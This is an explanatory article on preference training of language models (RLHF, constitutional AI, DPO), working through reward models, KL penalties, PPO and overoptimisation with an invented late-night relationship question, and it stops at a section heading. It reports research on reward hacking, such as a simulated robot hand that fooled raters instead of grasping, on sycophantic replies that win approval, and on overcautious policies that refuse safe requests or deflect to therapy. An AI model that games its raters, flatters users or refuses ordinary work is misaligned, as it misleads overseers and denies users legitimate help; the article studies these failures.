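# RLHF, constitutional AI and DPO, and their focus on single-turn helpfulness and harmlessness

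## Preferences, replies and turns: the background

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), constitutional AI and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are methods of training a language model on judgements about which of two replies is better. Developers use them to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers people. In RLHF, human raters make the judgements. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for its Claude models, a language model does much of the judging, using written principles. DPO trains the assistant directly on the judgements, without the separate scoring model that RLHF builds first.

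Preference training became widely known in 2022 with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI credited the same methods for ChatGPT, which it released at the end of that year. Preference training is now one stage in a longer process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this process into imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preferences matter most where nobody can check the answer, such as how warm or detailed a reply should be.

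A recurring objection to RLHF, constitutional AI and DPO is that they evaluate one reply at a time for helpfulness and harmlessness, and so miss harm that builds up between a user and a system over many conversations. Readers need some vocabulary to assess this objection.

### From predicting text to answering people

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers split a vast collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A model that continues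 such pages correctly must have learned to multiply.

A base model makes a poor assistant. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions, asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lambert also gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that had been through the later training stages, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and stopped. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

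Developers can narrow the gap without further training by formatting the text as a dialogue. Marks and colleagues recount that researchers in 2021 placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

Supervised fine-tuning makes that behaviour the default. People write example requests with good replies, and the developer continues next-token training on these demonstrations, counting errors only on the reply tokens. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts. Tülu 3, from 2024, used around a million examples, most of them generated by other models. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe the effect as activation, because pre-training has already supplied the knowledge and a comparatively small set of examples brings out the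 habit of following instructions. Lambert accepts something like this for light training but rejects the stronger view that all training after pre-training only changes style, since reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores on a range of reasoning tests.

But a demonstration shows the model only one good reply, not which other replies would have been worse. Lambert gives two possible answers to a person panicking about a presentation the next day. One briskly tells them to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The other first acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through and gives them permission to rest. Both respond to the request, so a developer needs comparisons to steer a model towards the answer people like better.

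### Context, reply, turn and policy

Before a chat reaches the model, software converts it into one string of tokens. A chat template labels each message with a role (system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the person, assistant for the model) and separates the messages with special markers. The string ends with the marker that opens an assistant message. This whole string is the context, x, called the "prompt" in many papers. The model continues from there until it produces an end marker, and the text it adds is the reply, y.

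A turn is a user's message together with the assistant's reply, though Anthropic's *persona selection model* counts the two separately, as a "User" turn and an "Assistant" turn. From the second turn on, the context includes the earlier messages and replies, so a model can draw on a long conversation when it produces a single reply.

The same context can lead to many different replies, because the software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A policy is a rule that gives every possible reply a probability in a given context, and a language model is such a rule:

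π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, and the probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions to take by trying them and receiving rewards. In a chat, the action is the reply. RLHF, constitutional AI and DPO all change π so that some replies become more probable and others less.

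### The nightly question as a preference pair

Suppose that a user asks an assistant every night whether their partner still loves them. Tonight, the policy produces two candidate replies. Reply A only comforts the user, saying that of course their partner loves them and that they should try to get some sleep. Reply B also comforts the user, but then points them back to their own judgement by asking what they have noticed in their partner lately and what they make of it. Of a hundred raters who compare the replies, seventy prefer A and thirty prefer B. The case and the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

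Each vote yields a preference pair, which consists of two replies to the same context and a label for the one the rater judged better. Developers collect comparisons because they are easier to get than the alternatives. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write a good one. Raters could instead score each reply out of ten, but Xiao and Zhu note that it is hard to write a scoring standard that all raters agree on and can easily follow.

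The preference label holds little information. Anthropic's early interface let raters say how strongly they preferred a reply, on an eight-point scale, but training the scoring model reduced the answer to a win or loss. A win is also only relative, since the winning reply may be the better of two bad ones or, as with the nightly question, may beat another reply that many people would have been glad to receive.

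### From votes to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

To train on such votes, a developer needs a way to turn them into numbers. The usual choice is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

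A strength ratio of seven to three thus reproduces the raters' votes. Machine-learning papers prefer scores that can take any value, negative ones included, so they write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r. Dividing through by the strength of A gives the form in general use:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The gap that matches the votes satisfies σ(gap) = 0.7, so it is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A would win nine times in ten with a gap of 2.2, and 99 times in a hundred with a gap of 4.6.

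Only the difference between the scores affects how well they fit the votes, so scores of 0.85 for A and 0 for B fit exactly as well as 10.85 and 10, or −3 and −3.85. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading such a score as an absolute measurement. A high score for A indicates that raters prefer it to its rivals, but does not establish that A is good for the person who receives it.

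A reward model produces these scores for replies that no rater has seen. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a context and a reply. The developer trains it on many preference pairs by minimising a loss, a measure of error, which for each pair is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, preferred reply) − r(x, rejected reply))

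In the nightly question example, the loss on every vote is ln 2, about 0.69, when the two scores are equal. With a gap of 0.85 in A's favour, the loss is 0.36 on each vote for A and 1.20 on each vote for B, and the average over the hundred votes falls to 0.61. No other gap gives a lower average, because a smaller one understates A's lead and a larger one adds more loss on the thirty votes for B than it removes on the seventy for A. Real training sets don't need a hundred votes on one pair, since the reward model pools comparisons across thousands of contexts. InstructGPT's comparisons came from about 33,000 prompts.

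This arithmetic depends on assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences run in a consistent order, a single number determines them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and the comparisons are independent, with no effects from who is judging. Under the first assumption, raters who favour reply A over B and B over C must also favour A over C. Real raters can break this rule, for example by judging one pair on warmth and the next on honesty. Both *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) acknowledge that the assumptions fail in practice, and Lambert adds that preferences drift while people are labelling and shift with how the choice is framed. Lambert still regards the model as a useful approximation that often works well, and it remains the standard basis for reward models.

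For the nightly question, the most serious problems are reducing preferences to a single number and leaving out which rater made each choice. Perhaps all hundred raters felt torn and each chose A seven times in ten. Or perhaps seventy always choose A, the comforting reply, while thirty, who may have seen a friend caught in the same loop, always choose B. The score gap is 0.85 in both cases. The score also omits the raters' reasons. A rater who found A kinder and a rater who found B wiser each contribute one vote to the same scale.

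Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. The raters also compare two replies to a question that someone else asked, and they don't bear the consequences of the answer.

### The reference model and KL divergence

A reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and it is most reliable on replies that resemble those in its training data. A policy trained only to maximize its scores can drift into odd or repetitive text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore keep a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model, and measure how far the policy has moved from it so that they can limit the drift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that this limit preserves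 variety in the policy's answers, which might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one context it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

with the sum running over all possible replies. In words: take the replies that the policy now produces, and average the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become than it was under the reference model. If nothing has changed, the result is zero.

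If A and B are the only possible replies and the reference model gives each a probability of one half, a policy that chooses A 70 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.08. One that always chooses A has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69. The divergence is much larger when the policy adopts a reply that the reference model would almost never produce. If the reference model gives a reply a probability of one in a thousand, a policy that always chooses it has a divergence of ln 1000, about 6.9. Researchers often call KL divergence a "distance", but the term is loose because swapping the two models in the formula generally changes the result.

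RLHF multiplies this divergence by a number β (beta), which the developer sets, and subtracts the result, called the KL penalty, from the reward. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one lets it move further away to increase the reward. The penalty depends on how unusual a reply is for the reference model. If the reference model already gave a comforting answer half the time, training can make that answer more frequent with little penalty, whatever its effect on the person who reads it.

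### The question

If the user asks the same question every night, getting reply A each time might simply help them sleep. It might also teach them to rely on the assistant's word about a partner it has never met, which is the kind of pattern that counts as a relational harm. A seventy-to-thirty vote on one evening's replies does not show which of these will happen. What do RLHF, constitutional AI and DPO optimise, and does it include what happens to this user over weeks?

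## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF trains a language model to maximise a reward model's score minus a KL penalty. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from March 2022, is the usual example because Ouyang and colleagues published the procedure with its data sizes and settings. OpenAI has long since replaced the model.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

The first step, supervised fine-tuning, gave OpenAI a starting policy and a reference model. Most prompts for the later steps came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on a web page called the Playground. Nearly half of the prompts in the comparison data asked for a new piece of text, such as a story or an advertisement, and only 8.4 per cent were chat.

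In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt from best to worst. Most of the replies were sampled from the fine-tuned model. Each ranking produced between six and thirty-six preference pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example.

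The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it scored the outputs of a 175-billion-parameter policy, because training a larger one proved unstable. To test whether it generalised beyond the contractors whose ratings it was trained on, OpenAI split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 per cent of the left-out group's choices, against 72.4 per cent for the training groups. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, so the reward models predicted a new contractor's choices almost as well as another contractor would.

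### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The third step changes the policy. Because the policy draws its tokens at random, a developer can't calculate directly how a small change in the parameters would raise the score. Reinforcement learning works by trial instead: the policy produces replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had tested on simulated robots and Atari games. One round of PPO in InstructGPT went as follows:

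1. The current policy wrote one reply to each of 512 prompts.
2. The reward model scored each finished reply. For every token, the program also subtracted β times the logarithm of how much more probable the token had become than under the reference model. These deductions make up the KL penalty.
3. A further network, the value function, predicted the reward that the policy could expect. The difference between the actual and the expected reward is called the advantage.
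4. The program adjusted the policy's parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage became more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so.
5. The next round began with the updated policy.

In the nightly question example, reply A (comfort alone) scores 0.85 and reply B (comfort and a question back) scores 0. If the policy produces each half the time, the expected score is 0.42, ignoring the KL penalty. A then has an advantage of 0.42 and B one of −0.42, so the update favours A. Once the policy produces A nine times in ten, the expected score is 0.76. A's advantage has shrunk to 0.08, but B's is now −0.76, so whenever the policy produces B, the update pushes strongly against it.

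PPO's distinctive feature is a limit on the size of each update. Advantages are estimated from one batch of replies, and a large step based on them can ruin the policy. PPO therefore compares each token's new probability with its probability before the update, and gives no credit for improvement beyond a set change, usually 20 per cent. If a token with a positive advantage starts at a probability of 0.10, raising it earns credit only up to 0.12 in that round. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with a 20 per cent limit averaged 0.82, and the version with no limit averaged −0.39, worse than random. The limit applies afresh in each round, so many small steps can still take the policy far from the reference model, and the KL penalty penalises that total distance.

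OpenAI ran 500 such rounds, or 256,000 replies, on about 31,000 prompts. Each trial ended after one prompt, one reply and one reward. Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit environment", after the slot machine, where each pull pays out separately. The calculation doesn't include whether the user in our example comes back the next night.

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse on some established tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI recovered most of the lost performance by mixing ordinary next-token training into the updates.

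Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 was prompted to follow instructions. Contractors who had supplied no training data showed similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction, and it did no better on tests for social bias. The two fine-tuning stages together used less than 2 per cent of the compute that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3.

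That was a strong result for a procedure that used few resources. But its main figure also comes from a human preference vote, which limits what can be concluded from it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when human approval is both the training signal and the test, raters will tend to miss the same faults in evaluation that they missed in training.

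### The objective and its optimum

Leaving out the next-token training that OpenAI mixed in, the quantity that RLHF maximises is

objective = average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the average taken over the prompts and over the replies that the policy gives to them. For any reward model, Rafailov and colleagues give the exact policy that maximises it:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

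Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one. Nobody can compute it for real language, because that would mean summing over every possible reply. This is one reason developers use PPO to approach the optimum. At the optimum, each of the reference model's probabilities is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score, and the smaller β is, the faster that factor grows.

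The formula is easy to derive when there are only two replies. Let p be the probability of A, and let the reference model give A and B one half each. As p increases, the expected score rises at a rate of 0.85, the score gap, and the KL penalty rises at a rate of β × ln(p / (1 − p)). At the optimum the two rates are equal, so the odds of A over B are exp(0.85/β), which is the raters' odds of seven to three raised to the power 1/β. If the reference model favours one reply, the result is multiplied by the reference model's odds of A over B.

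| β | A starts at 10% | A starts at 50% | A starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 70% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

If both replies start out equally likely and β is 1, the policy chooses them in the same proportions as the raters did. At 0.5 it favours the majority's choice more strongly than the raters did, and at 0.1 practically every user gets the comforting reply every night, although three raters in ten would have chosen the other one. InstructGPT's β was 0.02, for which the formula gives odds of more than a billion billion to one in favour of the comforting reply. These odds show only the direction of the effect, because real training runs stop well short of the optimum and the same β can constrain the policy tightly or loosely depending on the scale of the scores.

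The KL penalty does little to prevent this. At a β of 0.02, a model that goes from choosing A half the time to choosing it every time incurs a penalty of 0.014 and raises its average score by 0.42.

The outer columns of the table illustrate a result by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Even a reward model that represents the raters perfectly doesn't guarantee a policy that matches them, because the KL penalty carries over the reference model's biases. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the minority's reply disappears. They propose replacing the KL penalty with a reward for variety. The optimum then depends only on the scores and would give A 70 per cent from any starting point. In experiments with two open models, of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, a version adapted to natural text reduced the mismatch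 with the reward model's preferences by 41 and 29 per cent.

It is less clear that a policy should match the vote. Rafailov and colleagues observe that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers. Choosing the majority's answer more often than the vote share is useful when the majority is right. For the nightly question, matching the vote wouldn't help the minority much either, because a policy that draws B three times in ten gives it to users at random rather than to those who would prefer it or benefit from it.

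### What happens when the reward model is wrong

When the scores are wrong, optimisation runs into Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Ouyang and colleagues suspected a mild case of this in InstructGPT. They had told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the trained model declined to predict what a cannonball fired at high speed would do to a pumpkin.

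Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and used these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. For this they used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, a simpler method that samples n replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

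The gold score first rose with the proxy score, then flattened and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The number a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is an upside-down parabola, so the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak, if the formula holds that far.

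Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall in the gold score on replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may favour length without limit, and they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. With only ordinary random noise in the proxy, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would keep rising.

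Larger proxies and more comparisons postponed the decline, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance. Larger policies didn't overoptimise more. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty only had the effect of stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. A partial remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's replies and retrain the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues say developers can repeat this step indefinitely.

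Later work extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory the best achievable gain grows roughly as

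√( min( ln M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. More freedom to move brings nothing once K exceeds ln M, and it adds the risk of overoptimisation. More data helps very slowly, since doubling the gain takes the fourth power of the number of comparisons.

They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the labels had no noise, and the trend held when noise reversed a third of the labels. The experiments clearly rule out a gain proportional to M or to its square root. They distinguish √(ln M) from ln M much less clearly, and for the smallest proxy not at all.

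In both sets of experiments, a reward model defines what is good, so a policy can go wrong only by departing from that model's labels. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out a second gap, the one between what raters choose and what people actually want. If the comforting reply harms the user over time, the harm comes from this gap, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't close it.

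### One score for many raters

Developers also usually have less information than a seventy-to-thirty vote. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, and a single label doesn't show whether other raters would disagree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated labels would have helped to find those cases.

Casper and colleagues divide RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method. They consider reducing different raters' preferences to a single score a fundamental problem. Standard training treats disagreement between raters as noise around one right answer, so the majority's preferences prevail, possibly at the expense of groups with few raters.

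Votes may also fail to reflect how much more valuable one reply is than another. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one type of reply is always worth 1 to the rater, while the other is worth 10 in 40 per cent of cases and appears worthless in the rest. The first type wins 60 per cent of comparisons, although the second is worth 4 on average.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines when pooled comparisons serve the average user, and its results are more favourable if people choose with some randomness, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In the same example, a rater who sees a difference of only 1 picks the reply they prefer 73 per cent of the time, while one who sees a difference of 9 does so practically always. The reply preferred by the second type of rater then wins with 56 per cent of the votes, which is the right result for the average user. The hesitation of indifferent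 raters can therefore carry information about how strongly people feel. However, this depends on real raters hesitating in the way the model assumes, and it improves only the average. When users are unlabelled and each may supply just one comparison, the paper considers it infeasible to sort them into groups with separate scores.

The people who write the instructions also influence the score. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that annotators judge from their own standpoint, while project managers and clients often decide which values take priority. OpenAI researchers wrote the instructions and selected contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers' rankings. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

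### Answers that raters cannot check

RLHF depends on raters recognising the better reply, and on hard tasks they often can't. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time to evaluate a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. In another case, researchers used human feedback on flat images to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, because the raters couldn't tell this from a grasp.

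Casper and colleagues consider this problem fundamental as well. Because the reward model learns only from approval, training rewards a reply that misleads raters as much as one that deserves their approval. A wrong answer can score higher if it sounds confident or if it agrees with the rater, a tendency known as sycophancy in the second case. They also note that long conversations cost more to judge and that feedback budgets are limited, so developers must weigh including such conversations against the efficiency and quality of the feedback. As a result, they expect RLHF to work less well in long conversations.

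A rater comparing two replies to the nightly question can't see whether the user sleeps better, talks to their partner or asks again the next night. OpenAI had this problem during the InstructGPT project. For a time it asked contractors to mark outputs that were "potentially harmful", but it dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the text. Contractors instead checked the output itself for narrower signs, such as violent content or language that denigrates a protected group.

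## What "helpful" and "harmless" meant in the training data

In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published its own RLHF study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for which it had collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues wanted to test the training method rather than define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let their crowdworkers decide what the words meant. The two qualities soon became a standard target. Meta also focused on helpfulness and safety when it collected preferences for *Llama 2* (2023), and Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, count more than 200 models trained on Anthropic's data.

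### Two tasks for the crowdworkers

The workers held open-ended conversations, mostly with models of 52 billion parameters. At each step they chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or for help with any text-based job, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. The other task was red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Workers tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which the preference model learned to score lower.

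OpenAI's contractors judged replies to other people's prompts, whereas Anthropic's workers wrote the messages themselves, though still as a paid task. A typical conversation produced only about four comparisons, and early in the project roughly 20 workers supplied about 80 per cent of the data. Anthropic selected workers by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, without checking their choices between replies against a standard. It later found that its researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63 per cent of labels.

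The comparisons came from three kinds of model:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, before any preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies (usually 16), as scored by a preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained with RLHF | 22,000 | none |

Anthropic gathered the last group over about five weeks. Roughly once a week, it retrained the preference models and policies on the newest comparisons, then gave the new policies to the workers. It wanted comparisons between good replies, because the preference models had been trained on few of these and were least reliable at high scores. To check that the gain didn't come only from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on the initial model's comparisons and another on an equally large mixture from all three sources. Workers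 clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

### Reward, divergence and Elo scores

For much of the training, the policy's reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the policy changing only slightly. For small changes, the reward grows in proportion to the change, while the divergence grows with its square. In the nightly question example, suppose the policy initially gives reply A (comfort alone) half the time. Raising that to 60 per cent adds 0.085 to the average score, at a divergence of 0.02. Raising it to 70 per cent doubles the gain to 0.17 but quadruples the divergence to 0.08.

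To test for overoptimisation, Anthropic split its comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. It then optimised policies against one model and scored them with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's errors. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

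To compare finished policies, workers chatted with two at once and picked the better reply at each turn. Anthropic converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Elo lead / 400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons. One point of preference-model score equals about 174 Elo points, so the 0.85 gap between replies A and B is a lead of about 148 Elo points.

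Workers preferred the policies from the weekly retraining to those trained only on the earlier data, although the Elo scores did not match the preference models' predictions. Policies trained for helpfulness alone got higher helpfulness ratings than those trained for both qualities, but they were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. The model trained for both won about 57 per cent of comparisons with replies by professional writers. Bai and colleagues advise caution about that figure because many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions". Training also improved the larger models on most standard language tests, but it made small models worse.

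### The conflict between the two qualities

A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful reply, as did one trained only on red-teaming comparisons at identifying the more helpful reply. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right half the time, so these models had learned rules that were wrong for the other test. For example, a model that rewards full answers will give the better plan for robbing a bank a higher score, and one that rewards refusals will give "I can't answer that" a higher score even when someone asks for a recipe.

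Mixing the two kinds of data largely fixed this. Anthropic kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of each kind in steps of 10 per cent. Preference models trained on a mixture could judge both qualities, and the largest models were the least sensitive to the proportions. When Anthropic counted errors on harmlessness ten times as heavily, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in the smallest model and by 1.5 per cent in the largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, and therefore better at choosing which standard to apply.

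Early on, many policies also recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing or deflecting scores well on harmlessness and is easier to learn than being helpful, so training had optimized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. Anthropic wanted a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which the researchers called a "hostage negotiator". Their data contained few examples of this behavior because workers in the red-teaming task kept choosing the more harmful reply, which made the conversations increasingly harmful. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem.

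Chehbouni and colleagues later read about 4,200 conversations whose final reply counted as "harmless" because it was the less harmful of two. They judged only 11.8 per cent of these replies acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the harm. In 44.5 per cent the model failed, for example by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The remaining 43.7 per cent were harmful, but less so than the alternative.

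Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small models on the data. One of them, GPT-2 Large, refused 61 per cent of unsafe prompts and 34 per cent of safe ones after training on the full set, but almost none after training on the helpfulness part alone. The researchers conclude that some of the supposed trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from poor data and oversimplified objectives. They chose old models to be sure that any refusals came from this data, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a large current model would refuse. But their explanation fits Anthropic's account of how it collected the conversations.

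### Safe RLHF and its successors

Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons on different conversations, then trained one preference model on the mixture. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) kept the two qualities separate throughout. Annotators first marked whether each reply was safe in 14 categories of harm, then ranked the same replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they had to give one overall verdict.

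The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, whose output is positive for harmful replies and negative for safe ones. The policy then has to

maximise the average reward, while keeping the average cost below a limit

The program trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost. It raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below, so nobody has to set the balance in advance. After three rounds, the share of harmful replies on the test prompts had fallen from 53 to 2.5 per cent, and human ratings of helpfulness had risen by 364 Elo points.

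In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), Safe RLHF beat the starting model in 79 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 77 per cent on harmlessness. A newer method, which models the costs differently, reached 81 and 82 per cent. Ordinary PPO with only the helpfulness reward also beat the starting model on harmlessness, in 61 per cent of comparisons, so on these data the two qualities partly improved together. Anthropic found the reverse. The prompts probably explain the difference, because the two qualities conflict when the requested help is itself harmful, which is not true of most requests.

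Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, found that Safe RLHF made Mistral-7B, one of their three base models, overcautious. GPT-4o rated the trained model 8.5 for harmlessness but only 3.4 for helpfulness. For each quality, they instead trained one model to show it and another to show its opposite, then added the difference between the two models' parameters to the base model. The resulting model scored 7.4 for harmlessness and 5.0 for helpfulness, and a developer can adjust the balance afterwards without retraining.

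### What counted as harm

Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the workers' red-teaming prompts by topic and found racist language, offensive language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs, and irrelevant questions. A second analysis also found relationships as a theme. In most of these cases, a reader can find the fault in the text of the reply, such as a slur or instructions for a theft, so harmlessness in this sense is a property of the reply's content. Helpfulness depends on how well the reply serves the request, so the user's longer-term interests affect the judgement only if the user mentions them or the rater thinks of them.

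The content-based view of harm has lasted. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026) gives limits on toxicity, deception and privacy violations as examples of harmlessness requirements. *Safety as a Budget* (November 2026) sets one limit on useful help with harmful requests and another on refusals of innocent ones, and estimates both from the reply. These are sensible targets, and the limit on refusals directly addresses the overcaution that Anthropic ran into.

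*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest of these lists to covering relational harm. The data set's 19 categories of harm include psychological harm, which covers causing long-term anxiety or depression, and mental manipulation, defined as deliberate and covert influence for the manipulator's benefit. A comforting reply to the nightly question would hardly count as manipulation under that definition. It might contribute to psychological harm over several months, but annotators label a single question with its answer, so they would have to guess at the long-term effect.

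Leaving "harmful" undefined creates another problem, because some annotators may vote without having a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of human ratings and removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently. This changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

### The nightly question under each instruction

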